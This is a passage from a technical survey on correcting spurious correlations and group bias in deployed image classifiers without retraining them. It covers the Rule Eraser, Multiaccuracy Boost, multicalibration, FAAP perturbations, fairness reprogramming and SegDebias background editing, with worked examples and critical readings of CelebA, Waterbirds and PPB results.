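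A small calibration set drawn at random can miss the rare groups. The main calibration set for CelebA includes some 230 blond men. A random sample of about 160 photographs, a size Zhang and colleagues also tried, would contain one or two on average. About a quarter of such samples would contain none, and the average for men could not be computed. Someone who can label only a few images should therefore search for images from the rare groups. The calibration set doesn't have to match the true proportions of the groups, because the estimate gives each class equal weight.

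Training the patch model probably takes more images than estimating the averages. The correction in the worked example consists of two averages, one for men and one for women, which a user could estimate roughly from a few dozen photographs. Learning to infer gender from pixels takes far more, unless the patch model starts from a network that already represents faces well. A user could also train the patch model partly on images that have bias labels but no class labels, using the average for each image's gender as the training target.

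### Two cues at once

For UrbanCars, Zhang and colleagues trained one patch model for the background and one for the second object, and subtracted both:

$$\log\mathcal M(x)_j-\log\mathcal G_{\text{background}}(x)_j-\log\mathcal G_{\text{object}}(x)_j.$$

For the ordinarily trained classifier, the accuracy gap between backgrounds fell from 32.07 to 4.84, and the gap between objects fell from 28.01 to 3.25. Worst-group accuracy rose from 28.05% to 77.82%. The last figure is uncertain by several points because the test groups are small, but an increase of almost 50 points is far too large to be noise.

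Subtracting both corrections is right if the two cues are independent within each class and the classes are equally common, because the log-odds from the two cues then add up. UrbanCars is a favourable case because its cues are independent within each class.

Cues in real data often go together. If every man in a collection wears a tie and no woman does, a patch model trained for gender and another trained for ties would both learn the same correction of −2.72 for men. Subtracting it twice would raise the dark-haired man's score in the example from 0.01 to 0.70, so the classifier would call him blond. When cues overlap, it is safer to train a single patch model on one bias attribute, with a value for each combination of cues. However, every combination then needs its own calibration images in every class.

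### Comparison with methods that need more access

Zhang and colleagues compared the Rule Eraser with six other ways of correcting a trained classifier. They gave each competitor whatever access it required.

| Method | What it changes | Access beyond scores and a calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Equalodds (Hardt and colleagues) | Some predicted classes, at random | Bias labels for test images |
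| CalEqualodds (Pleiss and colleagues) | Scores in the better-served group, at random | Bias labels for test images |
| FAAP | The pixels of each image | Gradients |
| Repro | A learned border around every image | Gradients |
| CARE | The weights of selected neurons | Parameters |
| DFR | The last layer, by retraining | Parameters |

In the reported results, the Rule Eraser did very well on both fairness and accuracy in all six image tasks. Equalodds sometimes left a smaller fairness gap, but with a large loss of accuracy. For the "attractive" label, it reduced the gap to 1.06, against 2.30 for the Rule Eraser, but it lowered average group accuracy from the uncorrected classifier's 76.85% to 71.74%, while the Rule Eraser raised it to 78.76%.

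This comparison favors the Rule Eraser because the version of Equalodds in the experiment ignores the scores, which makes it much weaker than the version with group thresholds. With two classes, the Rule Eraser amounts to a group threshold, so a more informative baseline would have been an ordinary group threshold that uses each person's true gender. The difference between the two would have shown how much accuracy the patch model loses by having to infer gender from the image.

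Another useful baseline is missing, a new hair classifier trained with a method that uses bias labels. Someone with 27,000 photographs labelled for both hair colour and gender could train one and stop paying the vendor. The Rule Eraser makes most sense when the vendor's classifier has learned from far more data than the user could collect, or when the calibration set is too small to train a good classifier from scratch.

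## Correcting scores when no image has a bias label

The Rule Eraser needs a bias label for every calibration image. Many users have only scores and a set of images with known classes, such as old scans with confirmed diagnoses. They can still learn a correction from the classifier's errors if something in an image predicts how far off its score will be. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) do this with a procedure called Multiaccuracy Boost, which needs no bias labels at any stage. Users cannot tell from class labels alone which cue is spurious, so the result depends heavily on which images they choose.

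### Multiaccuracy and the auditor

Let $f(x)$ be the score for image $x$, and let $y(x)$ be 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. The difference $f(x)-y(x)$ is the *residual*. A blond man with a score of 0.30 for "blond" has a residual of −0.70. A classifier is *multiaccurate* for a collection $\mathcal C$ of functions with values between −1 and 1 if

$$\mathbb E\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big]\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal C.$$

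A function $c$ can mark a group, for example with 1 for men and 0 for everyone else. If $\mathcal C$ also contains the negative of that function, the condition keeps men's scores from being much too high or much too low on average. Nobody has to list the groups; for example, $\mathcal C$ might contain every weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, and one of those sums may happen to separate men from women.

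The *auditor* is an ordinary learning algorithm that searches for such a function by learning to predict the residual from the image. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the images into those the original classifier scored at 0.5 or below and those it scored higher.
2. Run the auditor on all the images, on the low-scoring ones and on the high-scoring ones. Keep the function $h$ with the largest $\mathbb E[h(x)(f(x)-y(x))]$, counting $h$ as zero outside its own set.
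3. If that value is at most $\alpha$, stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply the odds of every image in that set by $e^{-\eta h(x)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and return to step 2, ideally with fresh images.

On the logit scale, the update is a subtraction:

$$\operatorname{logit} f_{t+1}(x)=\operatorname{logit} f_t(x)-\eta\,h(x).$$

For a new image, the user gets the score, computes the functions from all the rounds and subtracts them from the score in turn. The patch model also subtracts a function of the image from the logit, but that function is based on an attribute the user has chosen.

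### One round by hand

Suppose the audit set has 100 images from each of the four groups in the hair task, but no gender labels. For simplicity, all images in a group have the same score. The auditor receives one number from each embedding, which happens to be 1 for male faces and 0 for female faces. The tolerance $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the step size $\eta$ is 3.

| Images | Score | Residual | $h(x)$ | Score after one round | Score after two |
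|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.345 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Dark-haired men | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.345 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Dark-haired women | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Blond women | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The first three groups have low scores. Among them, the auditor's best prediction for a male face is the average of −0.70 and 0.01, or −0.345. For a female face it is 0.10, because the only women with low scores have dark hair. Men are half of all the images and dark-haired women a quarter, so the value to compare with $\alpha$ is

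$$0.5\times0.345^2+0.25\times0.10^2\approx0.062.$$

The audit of all the images gives 0.060, and the audit of the high-scoring ones gives 0.001. The procedure therefore applies the update to the low-scoring set. The logit of each blond man rises by 3 × 0.345, from −0.85 to 0.19, which changes the prediction to "blond". After a second update, the largest audit value is 0.009, and the procedure stops.

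### What the guarantees cover

If $\eta=\alpha/4$, every update lowers the average loss by at least $\alpha^2/16$, so the procedure must end. This bound is very loose, allowing about 55,000 rounds in the example, where the procedure took only two with the larger step size. The image experiments of Kim and colleagues took five and seven rounds.

A second guarantee, which they call "do no harm", limits the damage to groups that the classifier already handled well. Take a group that the auditor can mark and that makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the images. If $\alpha\le\beta\gamma$, then

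$$\text{error after}\le 3\times\text{error before}+4\beta.$$

This bound allows considerable harm, since the error can triple even before the second term is added. Keeping the second term small for rare groups also requires a tiny $\alpha$. Blond men are 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so keeping the term below 20 points for them would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.0004. The number of audit images in the theorem grows at least as fast as $1/\alpha^2$, which is already more than five million at this $\alpha$.

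The definition also gives little weight to rare groups. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images, so they can contribute at most 0.0085 to the average. With $\alpha=0.01$, a classifier could give every blond man a score of zero and still pass the test for that group.

### The test on gender classification

Kim and colleagues trained a network to tell women from men in CelebA images, with 98.4% accuracy. They then audited it on two other face datasets. LFW+a, a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild, has a demographic mix similar to CelebA's. PPB, from the *Gender Shades* study of commercial face analysis, is balanced by gender and skin colour. The PPB audit set had only 855 images.

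The auditor was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It received the scores, the class labels and an embedding of each photograph from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The class was gender, so the audit images had gender labels, but the auditor received no labels for race or skin colour. It learned to predict a quantity that grows steeply for confident mistakes, rather than the plain residual.

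The table gives error rates on separate test images. The last column gives the rates after retraining the network's last two layers on the audit set, which requires access to the parameters.

| Test images | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| PPB, light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| PPB, dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
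| PPB, light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LFW+a, black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| LFW+a, other women | 23.4% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| LFW+a, black men | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| LFW+a, other men | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The PPB result is good evidence for the method, though the test set is small. Of about 88 dark-skinned women, the original classifier misclassified 35 and the corrected one misclassified 11. The accuracy gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women fell from 34.6 percentage points to 11.5, while the gap among men rose from 1.0 to 2.1.

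The LFW+a result is much weaker. The original classifier did about equally badly on black women and other women, so there was hardly any racial gap among women to close. The correction instead changed the balance between the two classes. Among the 6,880 test images, it corrected the predictions for about 170 women and introduced errors for about 135 men. These figures imply an overall error of 4.9%, down from 5.4%, although the paper reports 4.1%. Lowering the threshold for classifying anyone as a woman might have done as well, and the comparison with retraining does not rule that out.

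Retraining gave a lower overall error than Multiaccuracy Boost on both collections. But Multiaccuracy Boost did better when Kim and colleagues shrank the audit set, presumably because a linear auditor has fewer parameters to fit than two layers of a network.

### Why it can help a group nobody named

The auditor needs only a function of the embedding that correlates with the classifier's errors. It doesn't need a concept of skin colour, because an embedding good enough to reconstruct a face has to encode skin colour. On PPB, the first round's function had its largest values for women of both skin colours and its smallest for men in suits. The second round's function was largest for dark-skinned women. Looking at the images with the largest values can therefore also reveal the cue.

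This fails if the group is missing from the audit set, because the auditor then has no errors to learn from. Dark-skinned women made up about a fifth of PPB because its creators set out to include them. They used knowledge of the bias to choose the images, even though the auditor received no group labels.

It also fails if the auditor cannot represent the group. If the embedding discards compression traces, the auditor cannot detect a classifier's reliance on them. A linear auditor can also miss errors that depend on a combination of features, such as errors on men with hats and women without hats. On PPB, the classifier's own embeddings worked slightly less well than the autoencoder's. With embeddings from the classifier's last layer, the error for dark-skinned women was 13.6% instead of 12.5%, a difference of one person.

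The most serious failure for present purposes occurs when the audit set has the same spurious correlation as the training data. Change the worked example so that only 2 of every 100 men are blond. The average residual for men is now

$$\frac{2\times(-0.70)+98\times0.01}{100}\approx-0.004,$$

and the auditor finds almost nothing. If a quarter of the women are blond, all three audits stay below 0.01, so the procedure stops at once with every blond man still misclassified.

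A larger audit set or a cleverer auditor may not help. Suppose the scores are the true class probabilities for images like those in the audit set. Then for any function $c$ whatsoever,

$$\mathbb E\big[c(x)(f(x)-y(x))\big]=\mathbb E\big[c(x)\big(f(x)-P(y=1\mid x)\big)\big]=0.$$

Alavi's linear classifier, with its votes of 2.20 and 2.94, is in this position. It would pass every audit on data like its training data but still predict according to gender whenever hair and gender conflict.

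Real networks are often overconfident on new images, so an audit on skewed data may find something to correct. But the correction moves the scores towards the probabilities in the skewed data, where a male face still makes blond hair less likely. The user should therefore audit on images in which the correlation is weak or absent. If hospital tags are the suspected cue, scans from a ward that tags every patient would work, and they would need only diagnosis labels.

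### When opposite errors cancel

Multiaccuracy concerns a group's average residual, in which positive and negative residuals cancel. Suppose a classifier scores each of ten blond and forty dark-haired men as either 0 or 1. If it misses six of the blond men and calls six of the dark-haired men blond, the average residual for men is zero, even though it misclassified 60% of the blond men and only 15% of the dark-haired men. Unlike equalized odds, multiaccuracy does not constrain these two rates separately.

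*Panprediction* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a predictor is wrong on both of two equally common inputs, one from each class. Its residuals of +1 and −1 average to zero, so it is perfectly multiaccurate over the whole population. Multiaccuracy Boost would catch this particular case because it also audits the low-scoring and high-scoring images separately.

*Multicalibration*, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, extends this to every value of the score. For each group $g$ and each score $v$, it requires

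$$\mathbb E\big[g(x)\,(y(x)-f(x))\mid f(x)=v\big]=0,$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. In other words, the scores must be calibrated within every listed group, even when the groups overlap.

Multicalibration still doesn't give equalized odds. Pleiss and colleagues showed that an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when the groups have different base rates. Multicalibration also doesn't remove a spurious correlation that is present in the audit set, because a score that correctly reflects how rare blond men are in that set is multicalibrated.

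Multicalibration also needs more calls to the auditor than multiaccuracy does. According to *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025), the number of calls grows as $1/\beta^2$ for multiaccuracy and as $1/(\tau^2\beta^4)$ for multicalibration, where $\tau$ is the tolerated error and $\beta$ is the strength of the signal that the auditor is guaranteed to find. If both are 0.1, these rates give 100 calls for multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration, ignoring constant factors. Calibrated multiaccuracy, a compromise that requires multiaccuracy within groups but calibration only over all images together, has the same $1/\beta^2$ rate as multiaccuracy.

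Multicalibration, the stronger condition, can be worth the effort on images. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) correct scores with many small decision trees, which can use both the original score and the group. For a classifier of skin lesions, the calibration error in the worst group was 0.291 without correction, 0.169 after a simple multiaccuracy correction and 0.089 with the trees. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) reduced the worst group's error from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer on images of tissue, but found the algorithms very sensitive to their settings. On a set of online comments, fitting one increasing curve to all the scores, without using groups, left a smaller error in the worst group (0.032) than either multicalibration algorithm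 (0.043).

Both studies took the groups from recorded attributes, such as the patient's age and sex, so neither tests correction without bias labels. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by predicting the groups from the image. The predictors need bias labels, but these can come from a separate dataset. For one classifier of chest X-rays, correcting the scores within the predicted groups lowered the largest possible multicalibration error for the true groups from about 0.42 to 0.13. For two others, which started at 0.11 and 0.12, the correction made almost no difference. The measure again weights each group's error by the group's size, so a bound of 0.13 does not limit the error for a group with fewer than 13% of the patients.

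### A recent version for deepfake detectors

The closest recent successor to Multiaccuracy Boost on images is Face-Feature Tuning, from Brown and Russell's *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026). It replaces the rounds of auditing with one small network that takes the detector's logit and a face embedding from a separate face recognition model, and returns a new logit. Training uses only the labels "real" and "fake".

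On OpenForensics, a collection of real and altered faces, the method raised the accuracy of a small detector from 92.9% to 95.8%. Accuracy in the worst of 14 gender and ethnicity groups rose from 91.7% to 94.0%, and no group lost accuracy. Each group mixes real and fake images, so this is a less strict measure than the worst-group accuracy used so far. For a larger detector, the gap between groups in recognising fakes narrowed from 15.4 to 14.0 points, but the gap in false alarms widened from 5.3 to 6.3 points.

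The method did less well with a type of manipulation that was absent from training. The larger detector's accuracy rose from 41% to 64%, but the sum of the two gaps grew from 0.58 to 0.96. Because the small network learns to predict the class, it will also learn any spurious correlation in its calibration set. No experiment added such a correlation to measure the damage.

### Guessing the missing labels

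Another approach is to infer bias labels for the calibration set and use them in a correction designed for real ones. This is useful because all but one of the corrections compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* require group labels. According to *UNMASK* (2026), methods that retrain a model already infer groups from the model's errors or from clusters of its embeddings.

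Labels inferred from errors do not transfer well to score corrections. These methods assume that misclassified images are bias-conflicting and the rest are bias-aligned. In the hair task, misclassified blond people and correctly classified dark-haired people are then both labeled "man". The inferred gender is therefore equivalent to the classifier's prediction, with "man" for everyone predicted dark-haired and "woman" for everyone predicted blond.

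A patch model trained on those labels would learn to imitate the classifier, and a group threshold could not treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. Awasthi and colleagues' reassuring result about unreliable labels doesn't apply either, because it requires label errors to be independent of the classifier's predictions. Retraining can still benefit from such labels because it uses them only to decide which images to weight more heavily.

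Clusters avoid this circularity if they come from a separate embedding, but they may follow the wrong feature. If one cluster contains nearly all the blond people, the Rule Eraser has almost no dark-haired images there to average with. A user should at least check that every cluster contains enough images of each class. (Clusters can also guide the training of a new classifier on embeddings, which is a matter for a later section.)

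Brown and Russell tested setting thresholds by cluster instead of by demographic group. The group version sets a threshold for each of 14 demographic groups, which an existing face classifier predicts. The cluster version sets one for each of six to ten clusters of face embeddings. Both choose the thresholds that maximise accuracy in the worst-performing group or cluster of the calibration set. The table gives test accuracy in the worst-performing demographic group.

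| Detector and test | Uncorrected | Predicted groups | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector, familiar fakes | 91.7% | 89.9% | 91.9% |
| Large detector, familiar fakes | 92.9% | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| Small detector, new type of fake | 27.8% | 30.6% | 40.2% |
| Large detector, new type of fake | 31.2% | 37.5% | 48.0% |

Clusters did better than predicted groups in every comparison, but on familiar fakes they were no real improvement on leaving the detector uncorrected. The group thresholds made results on familiar fakes worse for the worst group, which suggests that they fitted chance features of the calibration set. On the new type of fake, the gains were large, but the corrected detectors were still right only 45% and 53% of the time overall.

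Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, tested calibration on face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. They compared calibration within 100 clusters with calibration within demographic groups, which were recorded for two collections of faces and inferred for a third. At a fixed rate of false matches, calibrating within clusters gave more true matches in six of nine settings, but in three of those six the gain was only 0.1 points. These figures are for all faces together, so they don't show which groups benefited.

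No published experiment appears to have used inferred bias labels with the Rule Eraser or tested cluster thresholds on a benchmark with a planted spurious correlation, such as Waterbirds.

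## Changing the image before it reaches the classifier

When a provider returns only the winning class, the user has no scores to correct but can still change the image before uploading it. One option is to alter every image slightly, so that people hardly notice the change but the classifier no longer picks up the bias attribute. Another is to remove the cue, for instance by painting over the hospital tag on an X-ray.

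### A perturbation that hides gender

Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can alter a neural network's answer even though a person sees no difference. Attackers use such *adversarial perturbations* to cause errors. Wang and colleagues' method, fairness-aware adversarial perturbation (FAAP), uses them to keep a deployed classifier from detecting gender.

They treat the classifier as two parts. The first, $g$, turns an image into an internal representation, and the second, $f$, turns that representation into a prediction. Both stay frozen. A new network, the generator $G$, computes a perturbation for each image $x$, so that the classifier receives

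$$\hat x=x+G(x),\qquad \|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le 0.05.$$

Under this condition, no pixel value may change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Another network, the discriminator $D$, receives the classifier's internal representation of the altered image and tries to tell whether it shows a man or a woman. It minimises the cross-entropy $J(D(g(\hat x)),z)$, a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, where $z$ is the bias label. The generator trains against it by minimising

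$$-J\big(D(g(\hat x)),z\big)-\alpha\,H\big(D(g(\hat x))\big)+\beta\,J\big(f(g(\hat x)),y\big).$$

The first term rewards the generator when the discriminator is wrong. By itself, it could make the generator swap the men's and women's representations, and the discriminator could then recover gender by swapping its answers. The second term therefore rewards the entropy $H$, which is highest when the discriminator assigns both genders equal probability. The third term penalises wrong predictions of the class $y$, so the generator cannot hide gender by ruining the image.

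Training alternates between the two networks. It requires a class label and a bias label for every image, as well as the classifier's internal representations and gradients. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on half of the CelebA training images, about 81,000 photographs. After training, the user runs each new image through the generator and needs no labels.

| Task | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
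|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 92.61 → 92.46% | 0.077 → 0.033 |
| CelebA, attractive | 82.43 → 79.73% | 0.568 → 0.062 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 95.63 → 94.52% | 0.530 → 0.101 |
| LFW, smiling | 90.42 → 89.80% | 0.147 → 0.053 |
| LFW, wavy hair | 78.69 → 78.04% | 0.155 → 0.065 |
| LFW, young | 83.81 → 81.34% | 0.552 → 0.291 |

For the "attractive" label, FAAP removed nearly 90% of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Some loss is expected because gender is a helpful cue on most test images. Retraining the classifier against an adversary did no better, with 79.56% accuracy and a gap of 0.072. On blond hair, FAAP left a smaller gap than retraining (0.101 against 0.159) at about the same accuracy. The weakest result is for "young" on LFW, which had only about 6,000 training images.

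Wang and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured it when they compared FAAP with their Rule Eraser, and Rule Eraser's score subtraction gave higher worst-group accuracy in all six tasks.

FAAP's generator takes the whole image as input and learns from class labels, so it could learn to recognise smiles itself and then add whatever pattern makes the classifier predict "smiling". The corrected system would in effect be a new classifier that uses the old one to output its predictions. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they also trained a generator with the accuracy term alone. On strongly biased smile classifiers, that generator corrected errors, but the Grad-CAM highlights fell on the eyes or the hair. With all the terms included, they fell on the mouth. However, these are a few selected pictures. A more direct test would be to add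 the perturbation computed for a smiling face to an unsmiling one and check whether the prediction changes to "smiling", which would mean that the generator is supplying the answer.

### The test on two commercial services

The experiment on Alibaba's and Baidu's smile detectors is the most interesting, because Wang and colleagues had no access to either model. They instead trained the generator on two smile classifiers of their own, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training against gender bias. Then they sent each service the 20,000 CelebA photographs mentioned earlier, with and without the perturbation. For Baidu, they counted both "smile" and "laugh" as smiling.

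| Service | Accuracy | Difference between men and women in the share called smiling | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 90.20 → 89.94% | 0.177 → 0.148 | 0.095 → 0.037 |
| Baidu | 90.47 → 87.58% | 0.182 → 0.141 | 0.104 → 0.039 |

Both gaps fell by more than 60%. Alibaba's service returned only a yes or no, which rules out score subtraction. Changing answers at random, as Hardt and colleagues do, would have required knowing each person's gender. FAAP needs neither scores nor gender when it is applied to a deployed service, and the perturbation still worked after whatever resizing and compression the services apply.

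The gaps make the two results look more alike than they are. Accuracy fell by 0.26 points at Alibaba, which is about 50 more wrong answers, and by 2.89 points at Baidu, which is nearly 600. If the gap is the sum of the differences for smiling and unsmiling people, and the four groups are about the same size, then accuracy at Alibaba rose by about 1 point in the groups that had been worse off and fell by nearly 2 points in the others. On the same assumptions, accuracy at Baidu fell by about 1 point in the worse-off groups and by about 4.5 points in the better-off ones, so the gap narrowed only because the better-off groups lost more.

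The experiment also had no control with random noise of the same strength, which might have narrowed the gap too. Smiling is an easy case, with an initial gap of only 0.1, so the test doesn't show whether a perturbation trained on substitutes could close a gap of 0.5. Wang and colleagues call the black-box result a side product because their design assumes access to the deployed model.

Still, this is rare evidence of a correction that worked on real services with the lowest level of access. However, the user needs many images labelled for the same task to train the substitutes, and bias labels as well to train the generator.

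### One border for every image

*Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the developers of the Rule Eraser) adds the same perturbation to every image, whereas FAAP computes a different one for each. The perturbation is either a learned border 20 pixels wide, placed around a shrunken copy of the photograph, or a learned patch that replaces a square of 80 by 80 pixels. As in FAAP, training aims to keep the classifier accurate while preventing a discriminator from recognising gender, but this discriminator receives only the classifier's output and the true class, not the classifier's internal representation. The method still requires gradients, along with class and bias labels for a tuning set of 1,627 CelebA images.

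Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant border can remove a bias that differs from person to person because the border supplies false evidence of gender. If it resembles a male face strongly enough, it outweighs the real evidence, and the classifier treats everyone as a man. They prove, for a simplified model, that the prediction becomes independent of gender within each class as the false evidence approaches certainty.

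Equal treatment of this kind can still be inaccurate. With Alavi's votes of 2.20 for hair and 2.94 for gender, treating everyone as male gives every blond person a logit of −0.74 and every dark-haired person −5.14. Men and women now have the same error rates, but the classifier calls everyone dark-haired. To classify hair colour correctly, the border also has to add about 2.94 in favour of "blond", which would move the two logits to 2.20 and −2.20. The accuracy term in training pushes it in that direction.

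To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues put three of their learned triggers on an all-black image. A gender classifier then predicted "male" with 80% to 92% confidence. This fits the explanation, although a framed black square is very unlike the classifier's training images.

The effect on hair colour depends on how much weight the training gives to fairness:

| Version | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
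|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 96.1% | 0.231 |
| Border, low weight on fairness | 96.1% | 0.171 |
| Border, high weight | 91.8% | 0.161 |
| Patch, moderate weight | 94.6% | 0.161 |
| Patch, high weight | 89.0% | 0.121 |

The border removed about a quarter of the gap without reducing accuracy, but hardly improved after that. The patch removed nearly half of the gap but lowered accuracy by 7 points. That is a poor trade-off, because only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so a program that labels everyone dark-haired would be right about 85% of the time and have no gap.

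The method needs little data. With about 160 images, a tenth of the tuning set, the border reduced the gap to 0.177 and kept accuracy at 95.1%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same images reached the same gap but lowered accuracy to 93.3%.

### Learning the border without gradients

A user who can only send queries can estimate the gradients. *BlackVIP* (2023) uses a method that takes two queries per step. Let $\phi$ be the list of numbers to learn, $L(\phi)$ the loss computed from the classifier's scores, and $\Delta$ a list of random values, each 1 or −1. The program moves all the numbers a small distance $c$ in the direction of $\Delta$, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

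$$\hat g=\frac{L(\phi+c\Delta)-L(\phi-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta.$$

The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because it uses a single difference to estimate the effect of every number. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size, a border 20 pixels wide contains 48,960 numbers. *ZIP* (2025) shows that gradient-free training gets worse when there are more numbers to learn.

Zhang and colleagues tried a gradient-free version of their border with 30 queries for each estimate. It still narrowed the gap but lost a lot of accuracy. They suggest using more queries, which would cost more on a commercial service. In *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024), 10,000 calls to one service cost $12. At that price, one pass over 1,627 images with 30 queries each would cost about $59, and training takes many passes.

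Learning fewer values helps, and the same work does this with a small network of about 9,000 learned values that computes a pattern covering the whole image. Even so, training with true gradients reached the same performance in one fiftieth of the steps. The method was meant to adapt a general model to new tasks, not to remove a bias. A faster version with about 1,000 learned values did much worse than the larger one on digits with a planted spurious feature, so it may be a poor choice for removing spurious correlations.

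The choice of loss also matters. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) tests several gradient-free methods that need no labels because they minimise the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which makes it more confident. This could easily make reliance on a spurious correlation worse, because a classifier that follows the background with complete confidence has minimal entropy.

None of this helps much when the classifier returns only the winning class. A slight change to the border rarely changes that class, so the two losses in the formula are usually identical and the estimate is zero. In that case, training on substitutes, as Wang and colleagues did, is more promising.

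### Removing the cue from the picture

If the cue occupies its own part of the image, the user can remove it without learning anything about the classifier. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) does this for CLIP. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of descriptions, such as "A photo of a waterbird", and picking the closest.

The user first names the part of the picture that defines the class, such as the bird or the hair. A detector called Grounding DINO finds it from a text prompt and draws a box around it, and a segmentation model then marks its exact outline. (For hair, Wu and Cai use a model that divides a face into its parts.) Everything outside the outline counts as background. The program then alters the background until it is equally similar to all the class descriptions. If $x_{\mathrm{bg}}$ is the image without the bird, $h$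 is CLIP's image encoder and $t_i$ is the embedding of description $i$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(h(x_{\mathrm{bg}}+\delta),t_i\big)-\cos\big(h(x_{\mathrm{bg}}+\delta),t_j\big)\Big]^2.$$

Wu and Cai's formula adds $\delta$ to the embedding, but $\delta$ must be a change to the pixels because they later paste it into the picture. The program stops when the similarities differ by less than 0.001, which takes less than 70 milliseconds on average on a data-centre GPU. It then puts the bird back, and CLIP classifies the result.

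SegDebias uses no calibration set and no labels of any kind, but its first step requires the user to know which part of the image the class depends on. That is often easier than listing every possible cue. The method also needs gradients through CLIP's image encoder to find $\delta$. Anyone can download CLIP and compute these gradients, but a customer who only receives embeddings from a paid service cannot use the method.

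| CLIP version and dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3 → 71.6% | 84.4 → 88.2% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA hair | 72.8 → 81.6% | 87.6 → 85.1% |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 25.8 → 36.4% | 79.8 → 74.8% |
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 41.5 → 50.2% | 69.1 → 61.1% |

The gains were substantial with the largest version of CLIP. BendVLM, a competing method that needs to know the bias attribute, reached only 64.3% on Waterbirds and 70.9% on CelebA. With the two smaller versions of CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose by about 10 points, but average accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points.

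The starting point of 45.3% is suspiciously low, though. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6% on Waterbirds for uncorrected CLIP ViT-L/14, which is higher than SegDebias's corrected result. Differently worded class descriptions could explain the gap between the two baselines, so CLIP users should try a few wordings before editing any images.

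### What to put in place of the background

Most users cannot optimise the background through the classifier, so they need a simpler replacement. Wu and Cai compared several on Waterbirds:

| Background | Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Masked out | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Filled with random noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Bird repainted onto a random noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
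| Optimised (SegDebias) | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Masking and repainting require only the ability to send images, so they work even when the service returns only the winning class. Masking recovered about two fifths of SegDebias's gain, and repainting recovered about seven tenths. Replacing the background with noise gave worse results than leaving it unchanged. An empty or noisy area is not neutral for a network that has never been trained on such images, and it may happen to favour one class.

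Rubinstein and colleagues tested masking without specifying what to look for. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out every object in the image, puts each on a grey background, and chooses one to classify. One version picks the object for which the classifier gives the highest probability to the true class, which users can't do because they don't know the true class in advance. The realistic version picks the object on which a group of five CLIP models is most confident.

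| Benchmark | CLIP, whole image | Realistic choice of object | Choice using the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9 with swapped backgrounds, accuracy | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |

The last column gives the paper's headline results, but a user should expect results closer to those in the middle column. On ImageNet-9, masking the wrong things hurt performance more than the backgrounds did. A user who knows that the picture should contain a bird can avoid much of this problem by using a detector to find the bird, as SegDebias does.

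Someone who receives scores can paste the bird onto several backgrounds, half water and half land, and average the logits, without having to find a neutral background. With Alavi's votes, the background contributes 2.94 as often as −2.94, so it cancels out and leaves the bird's vote of 2.20. This fails when only the winning class is available, because the background's vote outweighs the bird's in every image, so half of the answers are "waterbird" and half "landbird" whatever the bird is.

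### Cues inside the object

Masking works for a tag in the corner of a scan because nobody needs that corner for the diagnosis. It cannot separate gender from a smile or the size of a nose, since the same pixels show both. When the task concerns hair, SegDebias can neutralise the face, but the length and style of the hair may still indicate gender. In Coloured MNIST, the colour is part of the digit, so masking does not help, but converting the image to greyscale removes the cue completely. Compression traces cover the whole image. Saving every file again with the same settings may help, but it does not erase the traces of earlier processing.

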